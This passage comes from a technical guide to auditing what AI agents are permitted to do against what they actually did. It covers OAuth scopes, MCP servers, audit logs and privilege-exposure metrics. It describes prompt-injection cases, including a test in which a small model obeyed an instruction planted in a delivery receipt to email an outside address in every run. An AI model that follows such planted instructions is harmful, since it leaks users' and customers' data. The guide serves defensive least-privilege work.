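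Unit 42 also found that the deployment carried OAuth scopes for services such as Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and that customers could not edit them. The scopes alone gave the agent no access, because it also needed matching IAM permissions, which Google did not grant by default. An auditor who listed only the scopes would therefore have overstated what the agent could do.

The research was a demonstration in which the team planted a malicious tool in its own agent. A real attacker would have to compromise an agent or persuade a customer to deploy a malicious one. Unit 42 considers the second route plausible because developers freely share ready-made agents. Its parent company sells products against such attacks, but Google's response supports the main finding. Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses, and it has since changed the deployment process,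 so the original code may no longer work. Google also told the team that the service agent could not alter Google's production software images.

XM Cyber, another security company, reported two related ways to take over service agents in Vertex AI, and Google replied that the services were "working as intended". Google has a reason for this position, because a platform's default permissions have to work for agents whose tasks the platform doesn't know, including those that read stored files. Like the seller of a ready-made integration, Google has to guess what access those agents will need.

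Google now offers ways to start agents with narrower access. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes giving each agent its own identity, which by default can access the agent's own logs, sessions and memories, along with a few basics such as models. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* recommends custom roles containing only the required permissions. It also notes that predefined roles make setup easier, and customers in a hurry will probably choose them for that reason.

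### When people approve nearly everything

Instead of holding broad standing access, an agent can start with narrow access and ask the user for anything more. This works only if people read the requests. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. In the same product, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read some requests closely.

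Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company has a commercial interest in that change.

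Users also replace one-time approvals with standing permissions. Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover a whole programming language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off.

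These prompts are for commands on a developer's machine, so the 97% doesn't measure how many people accept an OAuth consent page. But it casts doubt on whether a narrow grant with frequent prompts stays narrow for long.

### The case for a broad grant

A broad grant can be a reasonable choice for an agent whose needs change from task to task, like the coding assistant that Parkinson and colleagues describe. With a narrow grant, the agent has to stop until someone approves each extension. Anthropic similarly notes that sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can touch, are safe but need configuring for each new capability. Anthropic also reports that, among business customers that adopted the automated check, its users complete about 25% more pull requests. Those users may have been more productive to begin with, so the figure is weak evidence of how much interruptions slow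 work.

A simple comparison captures the trade-off. Let p be the probability that the work will need a permission during some period, and c the cost if the permission is missing. Let q be the probability that someone or something misuses it, and h the resulting harm. Keeping the permission makes sense when

p × c > q × h

The shop's yearly archive is certain to run. If a failed archive costs $500 in staff time, the shop should keep the permission it requires unless the expected harm from misuse exceeds $500. The agent never needs the bulk export permission, because reading individual orders does the same job, so any chance of misuse is a reason to remove it.

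In practice q is hard to estimate, and too little access harms different people than too much access does. The employee who set up the assistant hears about a failed archive the next morning. If the assistant leaks the order records, much of the harm falls on customers who had no say in its permissions. An integrator who considers only the harm to themselves will therefore grant too much access, even with perfect estimates.

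Broad access is easiest to defend where someone can undo the agent's mistakes. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without a further check, partly because version control lets people review the changes afterwards. Nobody can take back a leaked customer list, and Parkinson and colleagues note that a disclosure can happen in seconds. They would prohibit permissions whose misuse is irreversible or require approval for each use.

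## Listing what an agent can do and what it did

The list of what an agent can do and the list of what it did have to use the same units. This takes some work, because a token carries scopes, a tool server offers tools, and a service's log records methods, the individual operations that a program can request. The auditor can translate scopes and tools into methods, but a method in a log does not reveal which scope or tool lay behind it. The comparison therefore works best at the level of methods:

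1. List the agent's identities, credentials, tools and tool servers.
2. Work out which methods each credential allows.
3. Remove what the agent's user could not do, and add what the agent can do by other routes.
4. Collect the records of use and match them with each other.
5. Sort the methods into permissions and mark each permission as used or unused, with the evidence.

### Credentials, tools and tool servers

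For each service, the inventory should list the identity the agent uses, the token or key it presents, and that credential's scopes and issuer. Each tool server needs its own entry, including the credential it holds for the service behind it. Each sub-agent, meaning another agent that the first can start or hand work to, also needs its own entry.

Many entries will have no scopes to write down. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used search engines for internet-connected machines to find 28,715 candidate servers, then sent each one an MCP greeting to see whether it replied correctly. They confirmed 7,973 live servers:

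| How the server checks its callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A fixed key comes with no standard list of scopes, so the auditor has to find out from the issuing service what the key allows. If a server checks nothing, an agent can use all of its tools without having been granted any permissions. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database, and anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records.

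The second credential, which a tool server uses for the service behind it, is also common. Of the 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues tested in full, 81 connected to another service this way. The 119 are a small and unrepresentative part of the 2,428, because the researchers had to leave out some servers, including 316 behind strict company access controls.

An inventory can only include credentials that somebody knows about. The guarantees in Parkinson and colleagues' proposal do not cover credentials missing from the declared deployment, and an audit has the same weakness. Searching the environment variables and settings files on the agent's machine reduces the risk of missing a credential, and any token found there belongs in the inventory.

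### Turning scopes into methods

Google publishes a machine-readable file for each of its APIs that lists the scopes that authorise each method. Microsoft publishes a similar file for Graph. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, downloaded these files, which contain 23,852 Google methods across 517 APIs and 22,305 links between Microsoft permissions and operations.

In Google's files, any one of the scopes listed for a method is enough to call it. Google's *Method*, the reference page for sending a Gmail message, lists full mailbox access, gmail.modify, gmail.compose and gmail.send. An auditor who assumed that all four were required would wrongly conclude that a token with only gmail.compose cannot send mail.

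The auditor then turns the table around. For each scope s, let M(s) be the set of methods that list s. The footprint of a grant g is then:

F(g) = union of M(s) over all scopes s in g

This often turns up operations that the scope's name does not suggest. In Google's file for Gmail, gmail.readonly allows an app to start or stop push notifications for a mailbox, and gmail.compose allows it to delete drafts permanently. If the shop gave its assistant those two scopes because they are the narrowest that cover reading and drafting, the assistant could still erase replies that employees had begun to write. A scope can also cover services other than the one it is named after. Xu counts 286 methods across 10 services under Google's "bigquery" scope.

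Microsoft's file lists delegated access to work accounts, delegated access to personal accounts and application access separately, so the auditor has to use the list that matches the agent's token. The file does not record when an operation needs two permissions together. Xu treats every listed permission as sufficient on its own, and an auditor who does the same may overstate what the agent can do.

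Mapping methods back to scopes is less reliable. Of Google's methods, 46% list more than one scope, and one lists 73. For example, both gmail.readonly and gmail.compose allow an app to list a mailbox's drafts. If a token carries both, a logged call to list drafts doesn't show which scope the app relied on, so an auditor who marks whole scopes as used or unused has to guess. It is safer to compare methods and return to scopes only when choosing a new grant.

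### From the granted set to the reachable set

The footprint covers only the token. The reachable set, which Parkinson and colleagues call effective authority, has four parts in an ordinary deployment:

A = (D ∩ U) ∪ P ∪ T ∪ S

- D is the footprint of the tokens that a user has delegated to the agent, and U is what that user could do without the agent.
- P is the footprint of credentials that belong to the agent itself.
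- T is what the agent can do through tool servers, including those that ask for no credential.
- S is what sub-agents and open sessions add.

If several users have delegated tokens, the auditor works out D ∩ U for each and combines the results.

Only the first part can make the reachable set smaller than the grant. For instance, Google offers a Gmail scope for sensitive settings, such as who may manage the mailbox, but restricts those operations to service accounts that an organisation has authorised to act for all its users. An ordinary user's token with that scope could not perform any of them. U also changes over time. If the user moves to a job with wider access, the agent can reach more even though its grant has not changed.

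Open sessions are easy to overlook. If an administrator gives an agent a narrower token but the agent still has the old one and it is still valid, the agent's reach has not changed. Yu and colleagues therefore take a snapshot of the reachable set before every call in their simulation. An auditor of a live system could approximate this by checking credentials on several dates.

T can include only what the server's tools offer or everything its credential allows, depending on how far the auditor trusts the server. The auditor should record both figures, because removing a tool reduces only the first, while narrowing the credential reduces both.

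### Three records of what the agent did

Evidence of use can come from the service, from a gateway or tool server, or from the agent. A gateway is a program that passes on an agent's tool calls and can refuse them.

| Record | What it captures best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The service's audit log | The method called and the credential behind it | Operations that the service does not log; which agent used a shared credential |
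| Gateway or tool-server log | The tool, its arguments and any refusal | Calls that go around the gateway; what the server then did at the service |
| The agent's own trace | The task and the steps that led to a call | Calls that a tool server makes on its own initiative |

An auditor who takes the exercised set from only one of these will probably get it wrong, and the errors will depend on the service. Most of them can occur in Google Workspace, the business version of Gmail and Google's office software.

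Google's *Gmail Activity Events* lists 34 kinds of event, including viewing a message, saving a draft, sending a message and permanently deleting one. It lists none for searching a mailbox, changing an ordinary label or creating a filter, so an agent could do any of these every day without leaving an entry in that log.

Log coverage also depends on the date, the edition the customer pays for, and sometimes whether the customer has switched logging on. Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) says that, since September 2025, the log has included an entry whenever Gemini, Google's own assistant, reads a message for a user. The absence of such entries from an earlier log is therefore weak evidence that Gemini read nothing. A separate log records the API methods that outside apps call, but according to Google's *OAuth log events*, only five of its more expensive editions include those entries.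 In the other editions, an administrator can see that someone connected an app, but not what the app then did. On Google Cloud, customers have to switch on logging to record who manages the platform's OAuth clients, according to *Example logs for Workforce Identity Federation OAuth application integration*.

The search page shows only the last seven days unless someone changes the dates, so an auditor who forgot to do this would compare 90 days of permissions with a week of use.

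Google's *OAuth Token Audit Activity Events* lists the fields logged for each API call, including the app's name and client ID, the method and the response size. Two agents that share a tool server will normally share its client ID, so their calls look alike. Workspace logs now have fields for an agent's name and ID, but Google so far fills in the agent's product only for flows built in its own Workspace Studio and says it will support other agents later.

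The opposite problem arises when many people share one agent. An article in The Hacker News by Wing Security, which sells tools for monitoring agents, describes a new employee with limited access who asks a marketing agent about lost customers and gets details he could not have opened himself. The log names the agent but not the employee, so the list of what the agent used is still accurate but doesn't show whose request led to that use.

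**Calls recorded under a user's name.** When an agent uses delegated access, Google's log describes each call as one the app made "on behalf of" the user. A report sorted by user would therefore mix the agent's calls with those of every other app the person has connected. Google's *Gmail log events* lists fields that can separate them, including the app's name, its client ID and the type of client, such as a web browser or a phone. These fields are usually enough to tell an agent's activity from the employee's own. The Gmail log also identifies the message, which the list of API calls does not, so an auditor who wants to know both the method and the message it accessed has to match entries from the two.

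**Refused calls.** A refused call should not count as use, but it is worth recording. It may show that the work needs a permission the agent lacks, or that something in a message tried to misdirect the agent. The fields Google documents for an API call do not include a result, so a log line alone does not prove that the call succeeded. The same log's "deny" event covers apps that did not get the scopes they asked for, for example because an administrator had blocked them, rather than refused calls. Google's *Access Evaluation log events* describes another log that shows which of the organisation's policies affected an app's access. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues record the tool the model selected, the authorization decision and the outcome as separate fields to avoid confusing them, and a gateway can do the same.

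A tool server can use some permissions only as a side effect, by making calls that nobody asked for. It might list a mailbox's labels before saving a draft, much as Google Cloud's web console reads a machine's settings in order to display them. The call will appear in the service's log but not in the agent's trace. An auditor should count the permission as used, because the agent's work required the call to be made under it, and note that the use was incidental.

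The agent's trace is the only one of the three that shows why a call happened, but it is the easiest for a compromised agent to falsify if the agent can write to it. Parkinson and colleagues include an append-only log of grants and calls among the trusted components of their design, and treat the model and everything it reads as potentially hostile. The same division makes sense in an audit. The trace can explain a call found elsewhere, but a clean trace does not prove that there were no other calls.

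### What a tool server's code adds

Logs cover only what has happened. Static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, can find operations a tool could perform but has not yet.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, applied it to 2,562 MCP servers from an online catalogue, MCP Market. Their software worked as follows:

1. It downloaded each server's source code and removed temporary files and bundled libraries.
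2. It parsed the Python, JavaScript and Java code into a structure that shows which functions the code calls. Where parsing failed, it searched the text for patterns instead.
3. It compared the calls with a list of sensitive functions in four groups: files, network, memory and system. The system group includes starting other programs.

Network functions appeared in 1,438 servers (56%), system functions in 1,237 (48%), file functions in 613 (24%) and memory functions in 25 (1%). These figures measure what the servers can do. Li and colleagues conclude that MCP servers often run with excessive privileges, but they did not work out what each server needed. A server that connects an agent to a web service, for example, can hardly work without network access.

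Their finding about popularity also looks doubtful. They report that servers with 10 or fewer stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity, account for 1,837 of the sensitive calls, and infer that less popular servers take more risks. But the totals for all the star ranges add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers, and the totals for each group of functions match the number of servers affected. The figures therefore seem to count servers, and most servers in the sample are unpopular. Dividing by the number in each range gives a different picture:

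| GitHub stars | Servers | Network functions | System functions | File functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 59% | 45% | 20% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 48% | 47% | 24% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 47% | 68% | 52% |
| More than 1,000 | 57 | 74% | 93% | 67% |

On this reading, popular servers are more likely to contain system and file functions, perhaps only because they have more code. Either way, an auditor should not assume a popular server is safe to skip.

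A permissions audit needs to establish which of the service's methods this server's code calls, a narrower question than the one Li and colleagues asked. Comparing those methods with the credential's footprint separates the unused permissions that some tool could still use from those that no tool can use. If no code calls a method, removing the permission for it should not break the current version of the server.

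Analyzing the code can overstate or understate what an agent can do. Code may contain a call that never runs, for example in an abandoned function. But Li and colleagues' software skipped third-party libraries, which many programs use to reach services like Gmail. An auditor who copied the design would have to add the libraries' functions to the list of calls to look for. Some servers also offer a general tool, such as one that runs any command the model writes. The code then doesn't limit what the agent might do, so the auditor has to rely on the credential and the rights of the account the server runs under.

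### The support assistant's mailbox

Suppose the shop's support assistant reaches the shop's Gmail account through a tool server it shares with an assistant that handles returns. The server holds one token, delegated by the support account, with full mailbox access. It offers three tools: read a message, draft a reply, and email a return label to a customer. The label tool is meant for the returns assistant, but the support assistant can also call it.

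The shop sorts the mailbox methods into five permissions, all of which the token covers: reading mail, drafting replies, sending mail, changing labels and deleting mail. The support account owns the mailbox, so its own rights don't limit the token, and the inventory lists no sub-agents or old sessions that would add permissions. A search of the server's code finds no call that changes labels or deletes mail, so only someone who controls the server or its token could use those two permissions.

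The shop's edition of Workspace records API calls. Over the 90 days, the log contains four methods under the server's client ID, all on behalf of the support account:

| Method | Calls | Match in the gateway log and the agents' traces |
|---|---|---|
| Get a message | 3,900 | 2,700 by the support assistant, 1,200 by the returns assistant |
| Create a draft | 1,150 | All by the support assistant |
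| List labels | 1,150 | No tool call; the server does this before saving each draft |
| Send a message | 1 | None |

The agent clearly uses its permissions to read and draft email. It also lists labels as a side effect. The gmail.labels scope covers both listing and changing labels, so an auditor who sorted by scope would mark label access as used because of 1,150 calls that changed nothing. An auditor who sorted by method would count listing labels as reading and mark changing them as unused. The API log contains no deletion method, and Gmail's own log contains no deletion event, although it has a category for one. This is fairly strong evidence that the agent did not use its permission to delete.

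The single sent message is harder to attribute. Gmail's log identifies the client as an app, which rules out an employee working in a browser, but both assistants use the same client ID. The gateway's log doesn't help because the gateway restarted that afternoon and recorded nothing for six minutes. The support assistant's trace shows it drafting a reply a minute before the message was sent, but no call to send. The shop keeps the returns assistant's traces for only 14 days. The returns assistant probably sent a label, as it is supposed to, but the auditor cannot rule out the support assistant.

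The gateway also refused one call in the period, when the support assistant tried to call a "create filter" tool that the server doesn't offer. Gmail never received the request, so it doesn't appear in Gmail's logs. The call belongs in neither list. Somebody should still read the message the assistant was handling at the time, because an attacker might want a filter that forwards mail.

The mailbox's part of the audit then looks like this:

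| Permission | How the assistant can reach it | Used in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Tool | Yes |
| Draft reply | Tool | Yes |
| Send mail | Tool meant for the returns assistant | Unresolved: one call that either assistant could have made |
| Change labels | Token only | No |
| Delete mail | Token only | No |

The shop counts five permissions as used: reading email, drafting email, reading orders, exporting orders and commenting on issues. It counts sending email as unused. If the support assistant did send that message, the correct figures are 6 used and 14 unused, and the auditor should give both possibilities. This uncertainty doesn't affect the choice of scopes, because Gmail has no scope that allows drafting without sending. It matters more as a possible incident, because employees are supposed to check every reply before it goes out. If each assistant had its own OAuth client,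 the shop could answer such questions from the service's log alone.

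## Measures of excess: counts, weights and time

The simplest way to turn the audit's two lists into a number is to take the permissions the agent could use but did not, and divide by all those it could use:

unused share = |A − X| ÷ |A|

For the shop's support assistant, this gives 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. If the assistant sent the one email that nobody could attribute, the share is 70%. An auditor can calculate it from just the inventory and the logs, and can use it to compare an agent that has 20 permissions with one that has 200. But the share also depends on decisions that have little to do with how much damage the agent could do, such as what counts as one permission.

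### What counts as one permission

The *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* from Oso, a company that sells authorization software, uses two units. "Permission usage" counts combinations of an action and a type of resource, so someone who can read 500 sales opportunities and opens one has fully used that permission. "Resource access" counts individual records, so users who open 10 of the 500 have accessed 2%.

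In one of Oso's examples, the share of permissions used is much higher than the share of records used. A sales manager has eight permissions, including viewing, editing and deleting any of 500 sales opportunities. Over 90 days she views 15 opportunities and edits three. She has used two of her eight permissions, or 25%, but has viewed only 3% of the opportunities and edited 0.6%. Oso's headline figure, that workers use less than 4% of their access, appears to use the coarser measure, the share of permissions used.

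The shop's figures vary even more. Suppose the assistant holds one broad scope for each service, the order system contains 10,000 orders, and each of the 1,200 tasks concerned a different one:

| Unit | Reachable | Used | Unused share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 3 | 3 | 0% |
| Permission | 20 | 5 | 75% |
| Order, counting only orders read one at a time | 10,000 | 1,200 | 88% |
| Order, counting bulk exports as well | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0% |

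The last two rows describe the same 90 days. An auditor who counts exported records as used will find no unused access to orders, because a single export, which the assistant shouldn't have permission to run, returns every order. Anyone who counts records should report exports separately.

*Ajar* shows that counting by tool can miss excess permissions, using calls that 97 benchmark tasks did not need. One baseline allowed each task exactly the tools it required but did not limit their arguments, so it had no excess when counted by tool. Weighted by harm, it let through 36% of the unneeded calls, and it allowed every call that 99 of the 609 planted attacks relied on. A baseline that also fixed the arguments let through 0.2% and allowed one attack. The percentages apply to the calls that *Ajar* generated, which are a sample of the possible ones.

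Counting individual resources raises the problem of what the total should be. Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, generated access policies from 4.7 million AWS log events. They point out that a file name on a common Linux file system can be up to 255 bytes long, so the number of possible names is far too large to use. They therefore count only the resources that appear in the logs for the periods under study. That suits a system with many users, but it leaves out any resource that nobody touched. If the support assistant were the only user of the order system and read orders one at a time, this method would count the 1,200 orders it read as the total and leave out the 8,800 others it could have read. The shop can avoid this by getting the total number of orders from the order system.

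### What goes in the denominator

Suppose the issue tracker's vendor adds 30 harmless permissions, such as viewing label colours, and the assistant's role picks them up automatically. The assistant uses none of them, so the share of its permissions that it doesn't use rises from 75% to 90% (45 of 50). If the shop then removes all 30, it can report that it cut two thirds of the assistant's unused permissions, although the assistant can still delete mail.

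Adding harmless permissions that the agent uses has the opposite effect. If the assistant gains 10 trivial permissions that it uses in every session, such as reading its own profile, the unused share falls to 50% (15 of 30), but the assistant is as dangerous as before. Reporting "15 of 20" next to "75%" makes such changes easier to notice.

Sanders and Yue reject the used share for large systems for a related reason. The number of used permissions depends mainly on how much activity the log contains, and the number of unused ones depends mainly on the size of the system. They use a pair of rates instead. Let V be every valid permission in the system, whether or not the agent holds it:

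over-privilege rate = |A − X| ÷ |V − X|

success rate = attempts the policy allows ÷ all attempts

If the shop's three services define 100 permissions between them, the assistant's over-privilege rate is 15 ÷ 95, or 16%. If the vendors add another 100 permissions that the assistant doesn't hold, the rate falls to 8% even though the assistant's access hasn't changed. The success rate counts every attempt, so frequent operations dominate it. If the yearly archive fails and the assistant's other 4,999 calls that year succeed, the success rate is still 99.98%.

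Another option is to divide by the needed set. *OverAct* (2026) compares the number of tools an agent called with the smallest number its task required. One extra tool doubles this ratio if the task required one tool, but raises it only to 1.33 if the task required three. The ratio can also look normal when an agent skips a tool it should have called and calls one it shouldn't have. At the shop, the assistant used five permissions and its work requires six, which gives 0.83 and suggests restraint, even though one of the five was bulk export. *OverAct* suggests splitting the comparison in two:

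- Of the five permissions the assistant used, its work required four, or 80%.
- Of the six permissions its work requires, it used four, or 67%.

Both figures require someone to have established the needed set.

An organisation with several agents also has to decide how to combine their unused shares. Suppose the shop also has a coding assistant that uses 20 of its 400 permissions, an unused share of 95%. The average of the two agents' shares is 85%, while pooling their permissions gives 395 unused of 420, or 94%. *Ajar* pools its figure for unneeded calls, so that tasks offering many dangerous calls count for more, and averages its figure for required calls, so that long tasks don't dominate. By the same reasoning, the pooled share is the better measure of how much unused access the shop has in total, and the average is the better measure of how well the shop fits grants to a typical agent.

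### Risk weights

Weights let an auditor count a dangerous permission for more than a trivial one. If w(p) is the weight of permission p, the weighted unused share is:

sum of w(p) over A − X ÷ sum of w(p) over A

Researchers have proposed several scales for measuring excess permissions. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) use theirs to decide which tools an agent should see at each step.

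| Source | Weights | What determines the weight |
|---|---|---|
| *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* | 1, 2, 3 | The permission's risk tier |
| Iyer and Suresh Babu | 0, 1, 4 | Whether the action is reversible, visible to outsiders or moves something of value |
| Parkinson and colleagues | 1, 3, 9 | Whether it reads, writes or administers |
| *Ajar* | 1, 3, 9, 27 | Whether it is reversible, and whether it affects other people or money |

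Suppose the shop's 20 permissions consist of seven that read, 11 that write and two that administer. On the scale that Parkinson and colleagues suggest, their weights add up to 7 + 33 + 18 = 58. The five that the assistant used account for 9 and the unused ones for 49, so the weighted unused share is 84%.

Weights only partly solve the padding problem. The 30 harmless permissions, each with a weight of 1, would still raise the share from 84% to 90%. On Iyer and Suresh Babu's scale, read-only tools have a weight of zero, so adding them has no effect, but permission to read every customer's mail also has a weight of zero.

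Bulk export shows how much the scale leaves to judgement. Exporting is a form of reading, so it gets a weight of 1, the same as viewing label colours. Parkinson and colleagues leave confidentiality out of these weights on purpose and deal with it separately. If the shop decides that export is as dangerous as an administrative permission and gives it a weight of 9, the two shares move in opposite directions:

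| | Export weighs 1 | Export weighs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted unused share | 49 ÷ 58 = 84% | 49 ÷ 66 = 74% |
| Weighted excess share | 44 ÷ 58 = 76% | 52 ÷ 66 = 79% |

If the shop raises the weight of export because it recognises the danger, its score improves. The assistant has used export, so the extra weight increases the denominator of the unused share but not the numerator.

Researchers who set weights generally admit that the numbers are a matter of choice. Parkinson and colleagues call the absolute values arbitrary, though they defend the order. Iyer and Suresh Babu say that the exact value of 4 matters less than the order of the levels and a wide gap between the top two. Two people labelled their tools, and where they disagreed, they took the higher label. They disagreed, for example, about whether creating a draft is low or medium risk, and whether changing a calendar event is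 high risk if the event might be a legal deadline. *OverAct* treats all categories of personal data alike, because weighting them would have required a further value judgement.

The choice of weights can affect conclusions. *Ajar* recalculated its results under six sets of weights and found that the ranking of 11 configurations mostly held. The rank correlation with the default never fell below 0.67, where 1 means an identical order. But individual systems moved a long way. One configuration of Permission Assistant, which predicts whether a user would permit a call, was the tightest of the 11 under the default weights and seventh when every unneeded call counted the same. The differences between most of these systems were already within the margin of error. Weights can also determine which of two grants counts as smaller.

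Mistakes in a few labels can have a similar effect. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) compared a language model's lists of the permissions that 60 tasks required with lists made by human labellers. The model's weighted score for wrongly granted permissions was 15.0. Reviewers then decided that the humans had been wrong in 10 of the 20 disagreements, and the score for the same answers fell to 2.0. An auditor who reports a weighted figure should therefore publish the weights and labels. Microsoft's documentation gave no formula for the Permission Creep Index.

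Adding up weights also misses dangerous combinations, a limit that Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge in their own scale. The shop's assistant can read mail from strangers, read orders and send mail. On the scale of 1, 3 and 9, these three permissions total 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, compared with 18 for its two administrative permissions. But the three together are enough for an attacker to leak a customer's details by planting an instruction in an email.

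Parkinson and colleagues handle this by labelling permissions with three properties: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and the ability to send something out or change something outside. If an agent's session involves one of the three, any extra access it holds counts 1.5 times as much, and if it involves two, 3 times as much. The system refuses any request that would add the third. Under that rule, the support assistant couldn't read strangers' mail, read orders and send mail in the same session. The rule works only if somebody has labelled every permission correctly.

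### How long the agent holds a permission

All these measures give the same result whether an agent holds a permission for a minute or for 90 days. Sanders and Yue note that the risk from an unnecessary permission grows the longer it exists, so they score policies over fixed periods.

Criswell, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *PrivAnalyzer*, measured directly how long programs held privileges. Linux divides the root user's power into separate privileges, which a program can permanently give up. The researchers counted the instructions each program ran while holding each set of privileges, and checked what an attacker could do with that set. The standard utilities for changing passwords and switching users could read and write device files for 97% and 88% of their execution, even after a compiler had made them drop each privilege once they no longer needed it. The compiler helped little because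 the programs needed some privileges until late in the run. When the researchers rewrote the programs to do the privileged work earlier, the figures fell to 4% and 1%. The 1% may be too low, because the checking tool timed out on most of that program's run and the researchers assumed the attacks were impossible wherever it did.

The same idea applies to agents. Parkinson and colleagues propose measuring "authority-time", the extra authority an agent holds added up over a task. In their example, a coding assistant fixing a failing build asks for read access, spends six minutes finding the fault, asks for write access, and gives up both six minutes later. With weights of 1 for reading and 3 for writing, that comes to 12 × 1 + 6 × 3 = 30 weighted minutes. Asking for both at the start and holding them for 20 minutes would have come to 80. The parameters are invented, and nobody has yet shown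 that an agent would behave this way.

### Exposure at each step

CreepScope, the protocol that Yu and colleagues published in October 2026, counts steps instead of minutes. It treats a task as a sequence of T steps and records what the agent can reach just before each one. In the letters used here, for step t:

- Aₜ is the set of permissions the agent can reach.
- Nₜ is the set that this step requires, and N is the set that the whole task requires.
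- Lₜ is the set that this step or any later one requires.
- Hₜ is the set that earlier steps required.

The measures are then:

total exposure = sum over all steps of |Aₜ − Nₜ|

stale-after-use exposure = sum over all steps of |(Aₜ − Lₜ) ∩ Hₜ|

never-required exposure = sum over all steps of |Aₜ − N|

left at the end = the number of permissions still reachable after step T

One unit of exposure is one permission that the agent could use at a given step but does not need at that step. Stale exposure comes from permissions that were needed earlier and no longer are. Never-required exposure comes from permissions that no step requires. The rest is early exposure, which comes from permissions that the agent already has and will need later.

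Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which an agent reads a file, changes a configuration and sends a message. Each step requires one permission. The table shows what the agent can reach at each step under three ways of granting access, with the number of unneeded permissions in brackets.

| Step | Everything at the start | Each permission when first needed, then kept | Each permission for its own step only |
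|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Read, configure, send (2) | Read (0) | Read (0) |
| 2. Configure | Read, configure, send (2) | Read, configure (1) | Configure (0) |
| 3. Send | Read, configure, send (2) | Read, configure, send (2) | Send (0) |
| Total exposure | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Left at the end | 3 | 3 | 0 |

When the agent gets every permission at the start, its exposure totals 6, of which 3 is early and 3 is stale. Granting permissions as they become necessary removes the early part, but the stale part remains because nobody revokes anything. Someone who saw only the total fall from 6 to 3 might think that permissions had begun to expire.

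Yu and colleagues then replayed their 12 constructed workflows, which cover storage, communication and cloud operations. They added a fourth policy, full access, which gives the agent every permission in its field. The averages per workflow were:

| Policy | Early | Stale after use | Never required | Total exposure | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 13 | 13 | 91.33 | 117.33 | 22.33 |
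| Everything the task needs, at the start | 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 | 5.5 |
| Each permission when first needed, then kept | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Each permission for its own step only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers follow from how the researchers built the workflows. Each has between four and seven steps, and each step requires one permission that no other step requires. An agent that holds all T permissions from the start has T − 1 unneeded ones at each step, so its total exposure is T × (T − 1). If permissions arrive one at a time and stay, the total is half that. For workflows of four, five, six and seven steps in equal numbers, the averages are:

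(12 + 20 + 30 + 42) ÷ 4 = 26

and half of that, 13, which are the published figures. The zeros in the last row also follow from the design, because the policy uses the researchers' own answer key to decide what each step requires. Yu and colleagues describe it as an upper bound, and say the replay demonstrates that the measurement works and doesn't show how common the problem is.

Total exposure under full access depends on how many permissions the researchers listed. It averaged 121 for the storage workflows and 115.5 for the other two fields. The difference of 5.5 is what one extra permission adds over workflows that average 5.5 steps. Padding the list therefore inflates exposure too, but only the part that comes from permissions that are never required.

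Splitting the total is still useful because each part has a different remedy. A narrower grant removes never-required exposure, later granting removes early exposure, and expiry removes stale exposure. Suppose an ordinary enquiry at the shop takes three steps, each requiring a different permission. With 20 permissions, the assistant has 19 unneeded ones at each step, for a total of 57. Of these, 51 are never required, 3 are early and 3 are stale. Cutting the grant would therefore remove far more exposure than making permissions expire within a task.

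If each of the 1,200 tasks took two minutes, the assistant worked for 40 of the 2,160 hours in the 90 days. During those 40 hours it held 19 unneeded permissions, or 760 permission-hours. During the other 2,120 hours it needed none of its 20 permissions, which adds 42,400 permission-hours. A token that expired after each task would remove about 98% of the total without taking away any permissions the assistant has during tasks. Expiry would limit when a thief could use a stolen token, but it would not help against a planted instruction, which can do harm only while the assistant is running.

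Yu and colleagues also define a weighted version of exposure that multiplies each permission by a risk weight and by the length of the step, although their replay gives every step the same length. The weighted and unweighted versions rank the four policies in the same order. Yu and colleagues keep the unweighted version as their main measure because others can recompute it without accepting their judgments of risk.

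### The live test

The replay involved no language model. In a separate test with one simulated mail task, Yu and colleagues had Qwen2 7B, a small model running locally, read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. In some runs, after the approved message had gone out, the model received a delivery receipt with a planted instruction to send a second message to an outside address.

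The model tried to obey the planted instruction in all 12 of those runs. Under the three policies that let it keep its permission to send, the second message went out in all nine runs. Under the policy that withdrew the permission after the approved message, the system blocked the second message in all three runs, and the model went on to archive the original. The model completed the required steps in all 24 runs, with or without the planted instruction.

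This shows that withdrawing a permission can stop an attack that has already deceived the model. It is little evidence of how often that would happen elsewhere, because the test used one model, one task and one planted instruction, and the three repetitions under each policy had identical outcomes. The instruction also arrived after the permission to send had lapsed. One step earlier, the permission would presumably still have been active, and it would have covered any recipient, because the software authorises operations by name only.

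### Which measure to use

| Measure | Useful for | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
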